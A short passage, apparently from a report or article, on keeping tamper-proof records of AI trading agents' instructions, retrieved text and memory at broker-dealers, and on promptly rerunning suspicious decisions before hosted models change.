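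An operator should store these records where the agent can't change them. American broker-dealers must keep electronic records either in a form nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that can restore the original. But according to Ren and colleagues, the rule doesn't settle whether an agent's instructions, retrieved text and memory changes count as records. Vendors can update hosted models without notice, so the version that made a trade may no longer be available months later. Investigators should therefore rerun a suspicious decision as soon as they can.
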